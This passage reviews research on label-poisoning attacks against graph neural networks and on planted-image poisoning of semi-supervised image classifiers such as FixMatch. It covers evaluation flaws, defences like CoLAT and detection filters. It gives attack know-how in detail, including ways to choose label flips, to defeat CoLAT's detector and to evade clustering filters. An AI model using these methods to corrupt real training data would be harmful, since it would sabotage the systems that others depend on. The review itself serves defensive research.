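Lingam and colleagues re-examined MG, LafAK and an earlier attack on label propagation by Liu and colleagues. They found six mistakes in how researchers had tested these attacks, some of which made the attacks look too strong and others too weak.

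Earlier studies made the attacks look too strong by testing them on GNNs with default settings. GNNs are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the defaults come from work with clean labels, so they may be poor choices for poisoned ones. A real defender would normally tune these settings. Trying 20 combinations was enough to recover much of the lost accuracy, and higher learning rates tended to help most. On Cora ML, each combination took 10 to 16 seconds, depending on the hardware, so the whole search took a few minutes.

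Choosing the same number of labelled nodes from every class had a similar effect. LafAK and the label-propagation attack flip labels in the two most common classes. If the defender's labels are a random sample of nodes, those classes have more labels, and it takes more flips to confuse them. Switching to random sampling alone reduced the damage from some attacks by up to 17 percentage points, and on average it made more difference than any other correction.

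The validation set had the opposite effect. Earlier tests on Cora ML used 140 labels for training and 500 for validation, and the attacker could poison only the training labels. The defender uses validation labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so 500 clean ones can reduce the effect of the poisoned ones. But a defender with clean labels could simply train on those, and Lingam and colleagues showed that a small set is enough. A GCN trained on only 20 clean labels per class reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora ML, 75.6% on Citeseer and 82.4% on PubMed.

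The remaining two mistakes make results hard to interpret. Studies did not report how much accuracy varied with the choice of labelled nodes, although the variation can be large. Under the old protocol, accuracy after the MG attack with a 20% budget had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. Studies also tested attacks only on undefended models. (This last criticism does not apply fully to Zhang and colleagues, who tested their own defence and two others.)

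In the corrected protocol, the labelled nodes are a random sample, the attacker may poison all of them, and the defender splits them into training and validation sets of equal size. Lingam and colleagues repeat the test for ten such splits and report the mean and standard deviation.

These corrections partly cancel out, but together they reduced LafAK's damage on Cora ML by about 9 percentage points on average across the models. In some settings on Citeseer and PubMed, the corrected protocol favoured the attacker instead. An earlier version of the work, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), listed five mistakes and reported that correcting them changed the results on Cora ML by up to 19.37%.

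Both versions report settings in which the best published attacks did no better than random flips. On Cora ML, this was true of MG at budgets of 5% and 15% once the defender had tuned the model. The 2024 paper also includes a test on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, where accuracy with 5% of the labels changed was 66.7% under MG and 66.9% under random flips. MG did more damage than random flips on CoraFull, a citation graph with 70 classes, where accuracy at a 30% budget was 31.7% under MG and 51.3% under random flips.

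### Stronger attacks

Lingam and colleagues then designed stronger attacks. The most successful one, SGC, targets a linear stand-in and is named after the simplified GCN it uses. It has the same averaged features and squared loss as LafAK, but gives each class its own column of labels, so it can handle more than two classes.

SGC differs from LafAK mainly in how it chooses the flips. LafAK tries to maximise the number of errors, which is hard to do exactly, so it relies on approximations and gradient steps. SGC minimises the total score that the stand-in model gives to the true classes of the test nodes. That total is linear in the labels, so each flip changes it by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. If the attacker has already decided which wrong class each label would get, they only have to calculate these amounts and flip the labels that lower the total most. If not, a linear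 programme finds the best choice. Lingam and colleagues prove that its solution never contains fractions of a flip, so it needs no rounding.

In the six-node graph, for example, the matrix $K$ shows that flipping $a$ lowers the true-class total by 0.91, while flipping $b_2$ or $b_3$ lowers it by 0.33. Flipping $b_1$ lowers it by only 0.24, because the flip also supports the correct prediction at $u$. With a budget of three, the attack flips $a$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ and makes both predictions wrong, whereas Liu and colleagues' greedy search gets stuck after $a$. However, lowering the total score does not always cause more errors, and the attack may use flips on predictions that are already wrong.

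A kernel-based version replaces the linear stand-in with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a two-layer GCN. The NTK is a formula for how training on one node affects the prediction at another when the network's layers are infinitely wide. It keeps some of the effect of the non-linear steps, but the predictions are still linear in the labels, so the attacker can choose which labels to flip in the same way.

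The SGC and NTK attacks can flip labels among all the classes or only between two. Because the multi-class version has more options, the best multi-class attack on the stand-in is always at least as strong as the best two-class one. But the two-class versions did more damage on average against a real network that the defender had tuned. One reason is that the multi-class attack exploits the squared loss, which real GNNs don't use. At a 20% budget on Cora ML, switching from the squared loss to the usual classification loss raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points under the multi-class attack but lowered it by 0.8 under the two-class one. Bissessur and colleagues use a multi-class attack from this paper under the name SMulti, which is presumably the multi-class SGC attack.

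Lingam and colleagues' meta attack follows the real network through its training. The table gives test accuracy on Cora ML under the old and corrected protocols. Stronger attacks produce lower accuracy.

| Attack | 5%, old | 5%, corrected | 10%, old | 10%, corrected | 20%, old | 20%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LafAK | 66.4 | 76.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 55.9 | 63.5 |
| Meta attack | 61.8 | 79.8 | 59.5 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 61.6 |
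| SGC, two classes | 66.8 | 76.6 | 60.8 | 69.5 | 49.1 | 55.6 |

The old protocol distorts the ranking of the attacks as well as the size of the damage. At a 5% budget, the meta attack appeared the strongest of the three, but it was the weakest once the defender behaved realistically. This result may understate what meta attacks can do, because Lingam and colleagues followed the network for only 15 training steps, whereas the defender could train for up to 1,000, and they lacked the computing power to tune the attack further.

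Under the corrected protocol, the two-class SGC attack is no better than LafAK at a 5% budget, 4.5 percentage points stronger at 10% and 7.9 points stronger at 20%. This agrees with the gain of up to about 8% that Lingam and colleagues report in their abstract. They also report a maximum gain of about 13% over earlier attacks, which probably comes from comparisons with other models or weaker attacks.

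As with label propagation, secrecy gives limited protection. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker used predicted labels for the test nodes instead of the true ones. Hiding the graph helped more: with a 20% budget, accuracy was 63.2% when the attacker had to build a substitute graph from the features, and 55.6% when the attacker knew the real graph. Even without the real graph, the attacker did about as much damage as LafAK did with full information.

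### What the stronger attacks did to existing defences

Lingam and colleagues tested CP and RTGNN, a method for training GNNs on noisy labels, and found both highly vulnerable. The RTGNN paper had reported good results with up to 40% of the labels wrong, but those errors came from random flips between fixed pairs of classes. When an attacker chose which labels to flip, flipping 10% of them badly damaged RTGNN's performance. AblationGCN, which is certified against changes to node features, was also vulnerable to label flips. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell from 79.2% to 71.8% at a 5% budget and to 54.6% at 20%.

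The attacks on linear stand-ins don't include CP's community task, so they are transfer attacks. The meta attack may also leave out the task, since Lingam and colleagues describe it with an ordinary GCN as the target. This doesn't weaken the case against CP, because an attacker who also considered the communities could do at least as much damage.

Bissessur and colleagues later obtained a similar result on Cora ML. Under the NTK attack, CP stayed within one percentage point of an undefended GCN at every budget. It did better than the GCN in some tests with SMulti.

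CP is particularly weak against two-class attacks. Suppose each community corresponds to one class and contains 20 of Cora ML's 140 training labels. An attacker who flips labels between two classes needs 11 flips, or 8% of the labels, to give one community a wrong majority, and 22 flips, or 16%, to do so in both. Once a community's majority is wrong, making its labels agree favours the wrong class. Random sampling gives common classes more labels and raises these numbers somewhat, but a 20% or 30% budget can still be enough.

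This does not explain why CP helps so little at smaller budgets, when most labels in each community are still correct. One possible reason is that the hidden layers have enough capacity for both tasks, so the network can learn the communities and still memorise a few incorrect labels. Another is that penalties on large weights and early stopping already protect a tuned GCN against overfitting, so the community task adds less. Nobody has published an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

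The second possibility also casts doubt on CP's original results. According to Lingam and colleagues, all the earlier poisoning studies used default settings for the models they attacked. The old and corrected figures for LafAK in the table differ by 7 to 10 percentage points, with no defence involved. If a defence improves on an untuned GCN by that much, ordinary tuning and a more realistic choice of labelled nodes might achieve the same gain. CP may have had a real advantage in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues made in 2020, but that does not show that it would help a defender who had already tuned the model.

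Many other defences were similarly tested against an attack that was weak, badly measured or designed for a different model. Such a test can't show whether the defence stopped the attack or the attack would have failed anyway. To rule out the second explanation, researchers would have to show that the same label flips seriously damage a well-tuned model without the defence. They would also have to try several strong attacks, because the ranking of attacks depends on the budget and the protocol. Certificates such as those in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* avoid the problem by covering every attack within the budget.

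## Noise-robust graph networks and contrastive adversarial training

RTGNN, which did badly once an attacker chose a tenth of the labels, belongs to a family of methods designed for random label noise. Because few defences deal with poisoning directly, researchers usually use these methods as baselines for new defences, including the most recent, CoLAT. These methods all limit the effect of any single label by using information besides the given labels. How well this works against an attacker depends largely on whether the extra information comes from the same labels.

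### Methods built for random noise

*NRGNN* (Dai, Aggarwal and Wang, 2021) gives unlabelled nodes more labelled neighbours, so that each depends less on any one label. It trains an edge predictor to reproduce the graph's existing edges, then uses it to link unlabelled nodes to similar labelled ones. A second network, trained on the denser graph, assigns pseudo-labels where its confidence is above 0.8, and the edge predictor adds links to those nodes too. The final classifier trains on both the given labels and the pseudo-labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random on the citation graph Cora, NRGNN reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a GCN and 74.8% for the community-based defence CP. Dai and colleagues prove that the extra links help on average, assuming that similar nodes share a class and that the given labels are right often enough. An attacker can break the second assumption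 in one part of the data by flipping most of the labels there, and the added links then spread the wrong class further.

RTGNN (Qian, Ying and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Training of Graph Neural Networks via Noise Governance*) also adds edges, but it tries to tell good labels from bad ones as well. It trains two GCNs side by side and treats a label as clean if both fit it with a small loss. Almost every label counts as clean at first, and the test becomes stricter as training goes on, though at least half the labels always pass. Where both networks confidently predict a different class from a suspicious label, their prediction replaces it. Other suspicious labels keep only a tenth or a hundredth of their normal weight. The method also uses pseudo-labels and penalises disagreement between the two networks and between neighbouring nodes. With 40% random flips on Cora, it reached 78.1%, against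 73.2% for NRGNN and 60.1% for a GCN. As with loss filters, a group of flips that support one another can be easy to fit. RTGNN would then treat them as clean and might replace the correct labels nearby.

PIGNN, introduced in *Noise-robust Graph Learning by Estimating and Leveraging Pairwise Interactions* (Du, Bian and colleagues, 2021), supplements the given labels with information about pairs of nodes. It trains one network to predict which nodes are connected and treats the output as the chance that two nodes have the same class. A second network learns the given labels, with a penalty for representing two nodes differently when the first network's output indicates that they probably share a class. The first network is trained without class labels, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot affect it. On Cora with 40% random flips, PIGNN raised a GCN's accuracy from 61.3% to 66.4%,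 but with clean labels it lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.0%. Du and colleagues say it suits graphs with high homophily. The wrong labels also remain in the training loss, as they do in CP.

CRGNN uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related items similar representations and unrelated items different ones. As Bissessur and colleagues describe it, the method makes altered copies of the graph by hiding some features and changing some edges, then trains the network to give each node a similar representation in every copy. It also trains connected nodes to have similar representations. The ordinary label loss counts only nodes whose predictions agree between copies, which limits overfitting to unstable labels. However, agreement shows only that a prediction is stable, and several flipped labels in the same neighbourhood could make a wrong prediction stable.

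Even with random noise, none of these methods does well on every dataset. In *NoisyGL*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods for noisy graph labels on eight datasets, with flips in both the training and the validation labels. On most datasets, at least one method beat a plain GCN. NRGNN clearly beat the GCN only on Cora, Citeseer and DBLP, a graph of co-authors. On Flickr, a social network with low homophily, no method beat the GCN. Wang and colleagues also found that seven noise methods designed for non-graph data brought little benefit. Three of those estimate how often each class turns into another, and with so few labels they mostly failed to detect any errors.

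### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Adversarial training is a standard defence against attacks on a model's inputs. At each step, the defender changes the training examples in the way that most increases the current model's error, then trains the model on them. The correct label stays the same, so the model learns to predict it despite the changes.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, say they were the first to use adversarial training against label poisoning. Their method, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine against a simulated attacker who flips the labels of influential training points. It stayed more accurate than the methods they compared it with as the attacker's budget grew. Unlike altered inputs, however, flipped labels teach the model wrong answers, so the simulated flips help only if the benefit of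 making the model less dependent on particular labels outweighs the harm from those errors.

CoLAT (Contrastive Label-flipping for Adversarial Training) applies adversarial training to graph neural networks. It starts with the labels the defender received, some of which may be poisoned, and repeats four steps:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a second network, the detector, on the same labels.
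3. Use the detector to score how badly each labelled node's label fits with its neighbourhood.
4. Take the $k$ nodes with the highest scores and give each the label that raises the classifier's loss most, excluding the label it has now.

The changed labels carry over to the next round, so the classifier trains on labels that keep changing. The defender uses the classifier for the final predictions and discards the detector.

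Bissessur and colleagues use a separate detector because a classifier's loss is also high on correctly labelled nodes that are simply hard to classify. The detector represents each node $i$ as a list of numbers $z_i$ of length one, so the product $z_i \cdot z_j$ measures how alike two nodes are, with 1 meaning identical. Each edge has a loss of

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - z_i \cdot z_j & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label,} \\ \max(0,\; z_i \cdot z_j - \gamma) & \text{if they have different labels,} \end{cases}$$

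where $\gamma$ is a margin between 0 and 1. A node's score is its average loss over its edges.

Suppose a node has four neighbours of the same true class, the detector gives every connected pair a similarity of 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. With correct labels, each edge has a loss of 0.1, so the node's score is 0.1. If the attacker flips the node's label, each edge has a loss of 0.4 and the score rises to 0.4. A correctly labelled neighbour with three other edges to correctly labelled nodes gets $(3 \times 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.175$. The flipped node therefore stands out, as long as most of the labels around it are correct.

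This loss needs a label at both ends of every edge, and the published formula does not cover edges with an unlabelled end. On most of the test graphs, nearly every edge has one. If the 140 training labels on Cora ML fall at random, only about 23 of the graph's 9,386 edges join two labelled nodes. On PubMed, with 60 training labels among 19,717 nodes, the expected number is less than one. The classifier's predictions could replace the missing labels, but the detector would then share the classifier's mistakes. Using the dataset's true labels would leak test labels into the defence and invalidate the results. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, but anyone repeating the experiments should check for it first, especially on PubMed, where CoLAT did best.

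### The comparison with other defences

Bissessur and colleagues use the data splits and protocol of Lingam and colleagues, in which the attacker may also poison the validation labels. They try 50 combinations of settings for each method and average the results over five runs. The main attacks are a version of NTK that flips labels between two classes and SMulti, which can use all classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with a GCN as the classifier throughout.

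| Data | Flipped labels | No defence | CP | RTGNN | CRGNN | PIGNN | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | None | 82.7 | 81.2 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| Cora ML | 10%, NTK | 64.7 | 65.6 | 58.9 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| Cora ML | 30%, NTK | 46.3 | 46.6 | 38.2 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| Cora ML | 10%, SMulti | 66.7 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 62.1 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Cora ML | 30%, SMulti | 35.6 | 37.6 | 43.6 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
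| Citeseer | None | 74.1 | 70.7 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| Citeseer | 10%, NTK | 67.2 | 51.7 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Citeseer | 30%, NTK | 33.2 | 33.9 | 31.4 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Citeseer | 10%, SMulti | 67.4 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Citeseer | 30%, SMulti | 41.0 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 30.9 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| PubMed | None | 79.4 | 78.8 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| PubMed | 10%, NTK | 69.4 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 |
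| PubMed | 30%, NTK | 35.2 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 45.7 | 76.4 |
| PubMed | 10%, SMulti | 74.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| PubMed | 30%, SMulti | 49.9 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 71.1 |

CoLAT has the highest accuracy in most rows, often by a wide margin. Among the other methods, PIGNN usually does best, perhaps because the labels do not affect its pairwise information. PIGNN beats CoLAT on PubMed with 10% SMulti flips and on Citeseer with 5% and 20%. On Citeseer with 20% flips, PIGNN reaches 69.8%, while CoLAT reaches 62.0%, about the same as a GCN with no defence.

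On Cora ML, CoLAT performs much worse with 30% NTK flips than with 30% SMulti flips. A likely reason, which also explains CP's weakness against two-class attacks, is that 42 flips are enough to swap nearly all of the roughly 40 training labels in two average classes, after which no defence that relies on the labels can recover which class is which. On PubMed, two average classes also have about 40 labels, but 30% allows only 18 flips, so more than half of those labels stay correct. This fits CoLAT's 76.4% there. With half of the labels flipped on Cora ML, CoLAT still reached 61.1% under SMulti but only 22.6% under NTK, which is also consistent with this explanation.

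CoLAT's gains were smaller on ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation graph. With 5% or 10% of the labels flipped, CoLAT and an undefended network were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. With 30% flipped, CoLAT raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.8% against the NTK attack, but only from 20.7% to 24.9% against SMulti. Neither attack could run on a graph this large, so Bissessur and colleagues split it into parts and attacked each part separately. Attacks on the whole graph might do more damage. More than half of the nodes also had training labels, so the experiment tested CoLAT on a large graph but not with scarce labels.

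Some of CoLAT's lead over the other methods may come from weak baselines. RTGNN reached only 63.0% on Cora ML with clean labels, almost 20 points below a plain GCN, whereas Qian and colleagues reported 82.6% for it on the similar Cora graph with a tenth of the labels wrong. On Citeseer, RTGNN did better with 10% of the labels flipped than with none. Both results suggest that it was poorly tuned. Fifty tuning trials cover at most about 1% of the 3,888 hyperparameter combinations listed for RTGNN, compared with 7% of the 729 listed for CoLAT. Bissessur and colleagues also gave every method hidden layers of 16 units, while RTGNN's designers used 128.

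The reported figures also contain what is almost certainly a copying error. In an extra test on Coauthor-Physics, a graph of physicists who have written papers together, CRGNN's four results under SMulti are identical to its results on Citeseer, down to the standard deviations. This does not affect the comparison between CoLAT and an undefended GCN, which is the more reliable evidence that CoLAT helps.

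### Why training on wrong labels helps

If CoLAT works by finding and correcting poisoned labels, its detector could do this once, before classifier training, without adversarial training. Bissessur and colleagues tested this version on Cora ML. They trained the detector for 100 rounds, flipped the labels it flagged, and then trained the classifier on the resulting labels.

| Flips on Cora ML | Gain from filtering once | Gain from full CoLAT |
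|---|---|---|
| 20%, NTK | about 1 | about 13 |
| 20%, SMulti | about 8 | about 26 |
| 20%, LafAK | 4.9 | 8.6 |

The gains are in percentage points over an undefended GCN. Filtering once achieves only a small part of the improvement under NTK and SMulti but more than half under LafAK, so the detector's first predictions are useful, at least against a weaker attack. The paper mentions early stopping for CoLAT but not for the baselines, which might have given CoLAT an unfair advantage. The classifier in the filtering test also used early stopping, and its small gain under NTK suggests that early stopping does not explain much of CoLAT's lead.

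The labels after training show more directly that label correction cannot fully explain the gain in accuracy. With 10% SMulti flips on Cora ML, the attacker had changed 28 of the 280 training and validation labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, moved 7 to another wrong class and left 11 unchanged. It also made 13 correct labels wrong. The number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31, yet accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. In another example, with 10% NTK flips, CoLAT restored none of the poisoned labels and still improved accuracy by about 10%.

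The number of wrong labels is a poor measure of harm. Of the 31 wrong labels in the first example, only 11 were still the ones the attacker had chosen. The attacker chose the 28 flips for their combined effect on the test nodes, so changing one of them to a different wrong class can weaken the attack. An undefended GCN scored 75.9% with 14 SMulti flips, not far below the 78.8% that CoLAT averaged with 28, which is roughly what one would expect if CoLAT had undone more than half of the attack. The 13 new errors are at nodes whose labels already disagreed with their surroundings, where the correct label may have been of little use to the classifier.

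The shifting labels may matter as well. If a suspicious node has one label in one round and a different label in another, the updates that it causes partly cancel out, and the classifier has no fixed label to memorise. CoLAT would then behave like a method that gives suspicious labels very little weight. RTGNN does this openly, but it chooses the labels by their loss, and in CoLAT that choice worked badly. When Bissessur and colleagues replaced the detector with a rule based on the classifier's loss, the gain with 30% SMulti flips fell from about 31 points to 5. With 30% NTK flips it fell to 0.4 points. (They give CoLAT's own gain in that case as 13%, but their main results imply 7 points; 13 is the gain with 20% flips.)

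The benefit depends on changing labels that carry little good information. In a further test, the method changed the labels that fitted their neighbourhoods best instead of worst. Accuracy on clean data fell to 68.7%, and under nearly every attack it was lower than with no defence.

The loss is largest for the class that the classifier considers least likely, so CoLAT should rarely restore a node's true label unless there are only two classes. Yet on Cora ML, which has seven classes, it changed 17 poisoned labels and 10 of them ended up correct. Picking at random among the other six classes would have restored about three. Bissessur and colleagues do not explain how a rule designed to choose harmful labels restored so many. Comparing CoLAT with a version that deletes the flagged labels, and with another that replaces them with random ones in each round, would show whether the choice of new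 label matters.

### Low homophily and the flip budget

The detector relies on homophily, which is low on Actor. On that dataset, CoLAT was slightly worse than an undefended GCN on clean data (27.8% against 29.4%) and under NTK with up to 20% of labels flipped. It improved accuracy from 20.0% to 24.4% with 10% SMulti flips, and from 10.8% to 14.4% with 30%. Even 14.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing evenly among Actor's five classes.

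CoLAT usually lowered accuracy on Amazon-ratings, another graph with low homophily. With clean labels, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 38.9%. Under SMulti, it was lower than with no defence at every budget except 20%, and under NTK it was lower with 5%, 10% or 20% of labels flipped.

Dropping the contrastive detector can help in these cases. On Actor, Bissessur and colleagues tried choosing labels with an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges, and with the GCN's own loss. With 30% SMulti flips, these versions reached 16.2% and 17.2%, compared with 14.4% for the full method. The GCN's loss, which was nearly useless for choosing labels on Cora ML, did best here, although the differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

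CoLAT can also slightly reduce accuracy on graphs with high homophily. Bissessur and colleagues say that it beats an ordinary GCN on clean data in all cases, which is true of the three datasets in the table but not of Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together. There, CoLAT scored 88.0% with clean labels against 88.5% for the GCN, and it was also slightly behind with 5% of the labels flipped. At 30% SMulti flips, however, it raised accuracy from 47.7% to 79.4%.

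The defender also has to choose $k$, the number of labels that CoLAT changes in each round. If $k$ is larger than the number of poisoned labels, CoLAT must change some correct labels. If $k$ is too small, much of the attack may remain. Bissessur and colleagues chose among 3%, 5% and 10% of the labels using validation accuracy, which poisoned validation labels can distort. They report keeping the chosen settings fixed across experiments, so one value seems to have worked for attacks of very different sizes. However, they did not vary $k$ in their ablations or report how much a poor choice would reduce accuracy.

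### An attack aimed at CoLAT

All of these attacks were transfer attacks, computed on simplified networks without CoLAT's detector or its changing labels. Bissessur and colleagues state in an appendix that they tested no attack designed to defeat CoLAT, and they accept that one targeting the detector or its assumptions about the graph might do better.

They consider a strong adaptive attack hard to build, because it would have to account for changes in both the detector and the classifier during training. Gradient methods would therefore probably struggle, and Lingam and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to follow a single network through training. An attacker could avoid the problem by proposing many sets of label flips, running CoLAT on each and keeping the most harmful. CoLAT is fast enough to make this practical. One run on Coauthor-Physics, which has 34,493 nodes, took 7.67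 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 4.23 seconds for a plain GCN and 859 seconds for RTGNN. An attacker could therefore test more than 11,000 sets of flips a day, starting with the NTK and SMulti flips that already do well.

An attacker could also use the detector's score to choose which labels to flip. In the earlier example with four neighbours, a lone flip had a score of 0.4. If the attacker flips a node and three of its four neighbours, the node's score falls to $(3 \times 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.175$. A correctly labelled node with three flipped neighbours and one correct neighbour gets $(3 \times 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.325$. CoLAT would then change the correct label before the flipped one, and would choose a new label that harms the classifier. Labelled nodes are seldom neighbours on a graph like Cora ML, so the attacker may not find many such groups. But if the detector takes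 the missing labels from the classifier's predictions, the flipped nodes don't have to be neighbours, as long as the flips make the classifier mislabel the unlabelled nodes around them.

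## Filtering poisoned unlabelled data in pseudo-label training

CoLAT and the other defences so far protect labels that people supplied. They do not address an attacker who leaves those labels alone and plants unlabelled images to mislead a model that trains on pseudo-labels.

### How FixMatch learns from its own guesses

FixMatch needs only 250 labelled images to get its error on CIFAR-10 down to about 5%. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe its training in detail. Each step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones, and FixMatch treats each unlabelled image $u_i$ as follows:

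1. Make a slightly altered copy, $T_w(u_i)$, by flipping or cropping the image, and predict its class.
2. If the network's confidence is above 0.95, take the predicted class as the pseudo-label $\hat{y}_i$. Otherwise ignore the image in this step.
3. Make a heavily altered copy, $T_s(u_i)$, for example by shifting its colours or blanking out a patch, and train the network to give this copy the label $\hat{y}_i$.

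The loss on the unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_i m_i\, H\big(\hat{y}_i,\, f(T_s(u_i))\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $H$ is the usual classification loss, and $m_i$ is 1 if the image passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. FixMatch adds this to the ordinary loss on the labelled images.

The threshold filters out low-confidence predictions but does not check whether the remaining ones are correct. It also turns a prediction with a confidence of 0.96 into a label treated as certain in training, and an attacker can exploit this rounding.

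### A chain of planted images

Carlini's attacker wants the model to give one particular image, the target, a particular wrong label. The attacker picks a labelled image that really belongs to the desired class, the source, and plants a series of images that change gradually from the source into the target. In the simplest version these are pixel-by-pixel blends,

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{source}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{target}},$$

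with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1.

The model soon learns to classify the source, because the source is labelled. The label then spreads from each blend to the next, as labels do between similar images in ordinary training. In one FixMatch run, the model learned the source's label after about ten epochs (passes through the training data), and the label reached the target at epoch 80.

The label travels so far because FixMatch rounds its predictions. Each link in the chain that passes the threshold is then treated like a labelled image, so the label does not fade with distance as it does in label propagation. Suppose that, in label propagation, ten planted nodes form a chain from a positive labelled node to a target, that the target's only other neighbour is a negative labelled node, and that every edge has a weight of 1. The target's score is then $-0.83$, and a longer chain would bring it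 closer to $-1$.

The blends between the source and target images must be close enough together for the label to spread from one to the next. Carlini compared eleven ways of spacing them, making eight attempts on FixMatch with each and planting about 50 images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, per attempt. The best spacing put three times as many blends near the source as near the target, and succeeded in seven of its eight attempts. A spacing with very few blends near the target never succeeded, because the label usually spread only about nine tenths of the way.

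The next table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded for the three most accurate learners. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 has 100,000 unlabelled images from a slightly different source than its 1,000 labelled ones. The other two datasets had 40 labels each.

| Learner | CIFAR-10, 0.1% planted | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
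| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when 0.1% of the unlabelled images were planted and in 91% when 0.5% were. The models' accuracy on other images did not change, so a defender who looked only at accuracy would not notice the attack.

Each cell covers only eight attempts, and success depends heavily on the choice of images. Carlini also trained 1,600 models, one for every pairing of 40 sources with 40 targets, using half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training time. The attack succeeded in 51% of these runs. It worked about 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% for "horse". He could not explain why some images are easier to attack.

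An attacker who doesn't know any of the labelled images can still start the chain from an unlabelled image of the desired class, and add further chains to similar images so that the model is more likely to label the start correctly. When 1% of the unlabelled data was planted, about half of these attacks made the model give the target the desired label, and all of them made it misclassify the target.

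### Accurate learners were easier to poison

Carlini tested seven semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 0.2% planted images. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely succeeded against four older methods (Virtual Adversarial Training, PiModel, Mean Teacher and the original Pseudo Labels), none of which got much above 60% accuracy. When he made the three leading methods less accurate by training smaller models for fewer steps, they also became harder to poison. He argues that better methods extract more from the unlabelled data, so they also learn more from the planted images. If so, progress in semi-supervised learning will make these attacks more effective.

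The second part of this evidence is ambiguous. A label needs time to spread along the chain, so shorter training could protect a model even if accuracy had no effect.

Adding labels raises a model's accuracy and often makes it less vulnerable to poisoning. When Carlini increased the number of labels on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 4,000, the number of successful attacks out of eight fell from five to one for MixMatch and from five to two for UDA, but stayed at seven for FixMatch. Vulnerability seems to depend on how much a model relies on its own predictions, and accuracy rises with that reliance only when the number of labels stays the same.

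### Searching the data for planted images

Two general defences against poisoning are poorly suited to this attack. One is to retrain the finished model on clean data, but a defender who uses semi-supervised learning usually has little clean labelled data. The other is differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Carlini notes that this protection weakens exponentially with the number of planted examples and works against at most three to five.

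He therefore looked for ways to find the planted images, so that a person could review a small number of suspicious ones. Reviewing them takes less effort than labelling because the reviewer only has to decide, for example, whether a picture looks like a dog, not which breed it is.

His first filter uses the fact that pixel-by-pixel blends of two images lie on a straight line, which three unrelated photographs almost never do. The defender repeatedly picks three images at random and checks whether they are collinear. This finds the planted images in less than ten minutes on one GPU.

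The attacker can avoid straight lines by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. They find the lists that best reproduce the source and the target, then move gradually from one to the other. The images in between are not pixel blends and look more natural to a human reviewer. With 1% planted, this attack succeeded nine times in ten. Carlini says the collinearity test cannot detect it. But the GAN reproduces the two original images only approximately, so his version uses short pixel blends at both ends to close the gap. A thorough test might detect these blends if they contain three or more images, and the attacker would then have to use fewer or bend the path there too.

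The second filter can also detect curved chains. It starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measured by pixel difference, until no two are close enough to merge. Neighbouring images in a chain are very similar, so the planted images end up together. In Carlini's tests they formed the largest cluster, and removing it stopped the attack.

This filter works only if the planted images have similar pixel values. Carlini argues that an attacker could evade it by slightly changing the images' colours or shifting them by a few pixels. He did not test this, but FixMatch's training suggests that it would work, because the network learns to give an image the same label after these kinds of changes. The filter would therefore measure the altered images as far apart, while the network would still treat them as similar. An attacker with several targets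 would also create several clusters, and a defender who removed only the largest would miss the rest.

### Watching how predictions change

For the third filter, Carlini examines how predictions change during training, instead of comparing the images, for signs of which images influence one another. Many images influence the pseudo-label of a normal unlabelled image, while a planted image depends almost entirely on the images next to it in its chain.

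After each epoch, the defender records the model's class probabilities for every unlabelled image. Let $\mu_i^{(a,b)}$ be the list of changes in the prediction for image $u_i$ from epoch $a$ to epoch $b$. With $K$ epochs in total, the influence of $u_i$ on $u_j$ is

$$\text{Influence}(u_i, u_j) = \left\lVert \mu_i^{(0,\,K-2)} - \mu_j^{(1,\,K-1)} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

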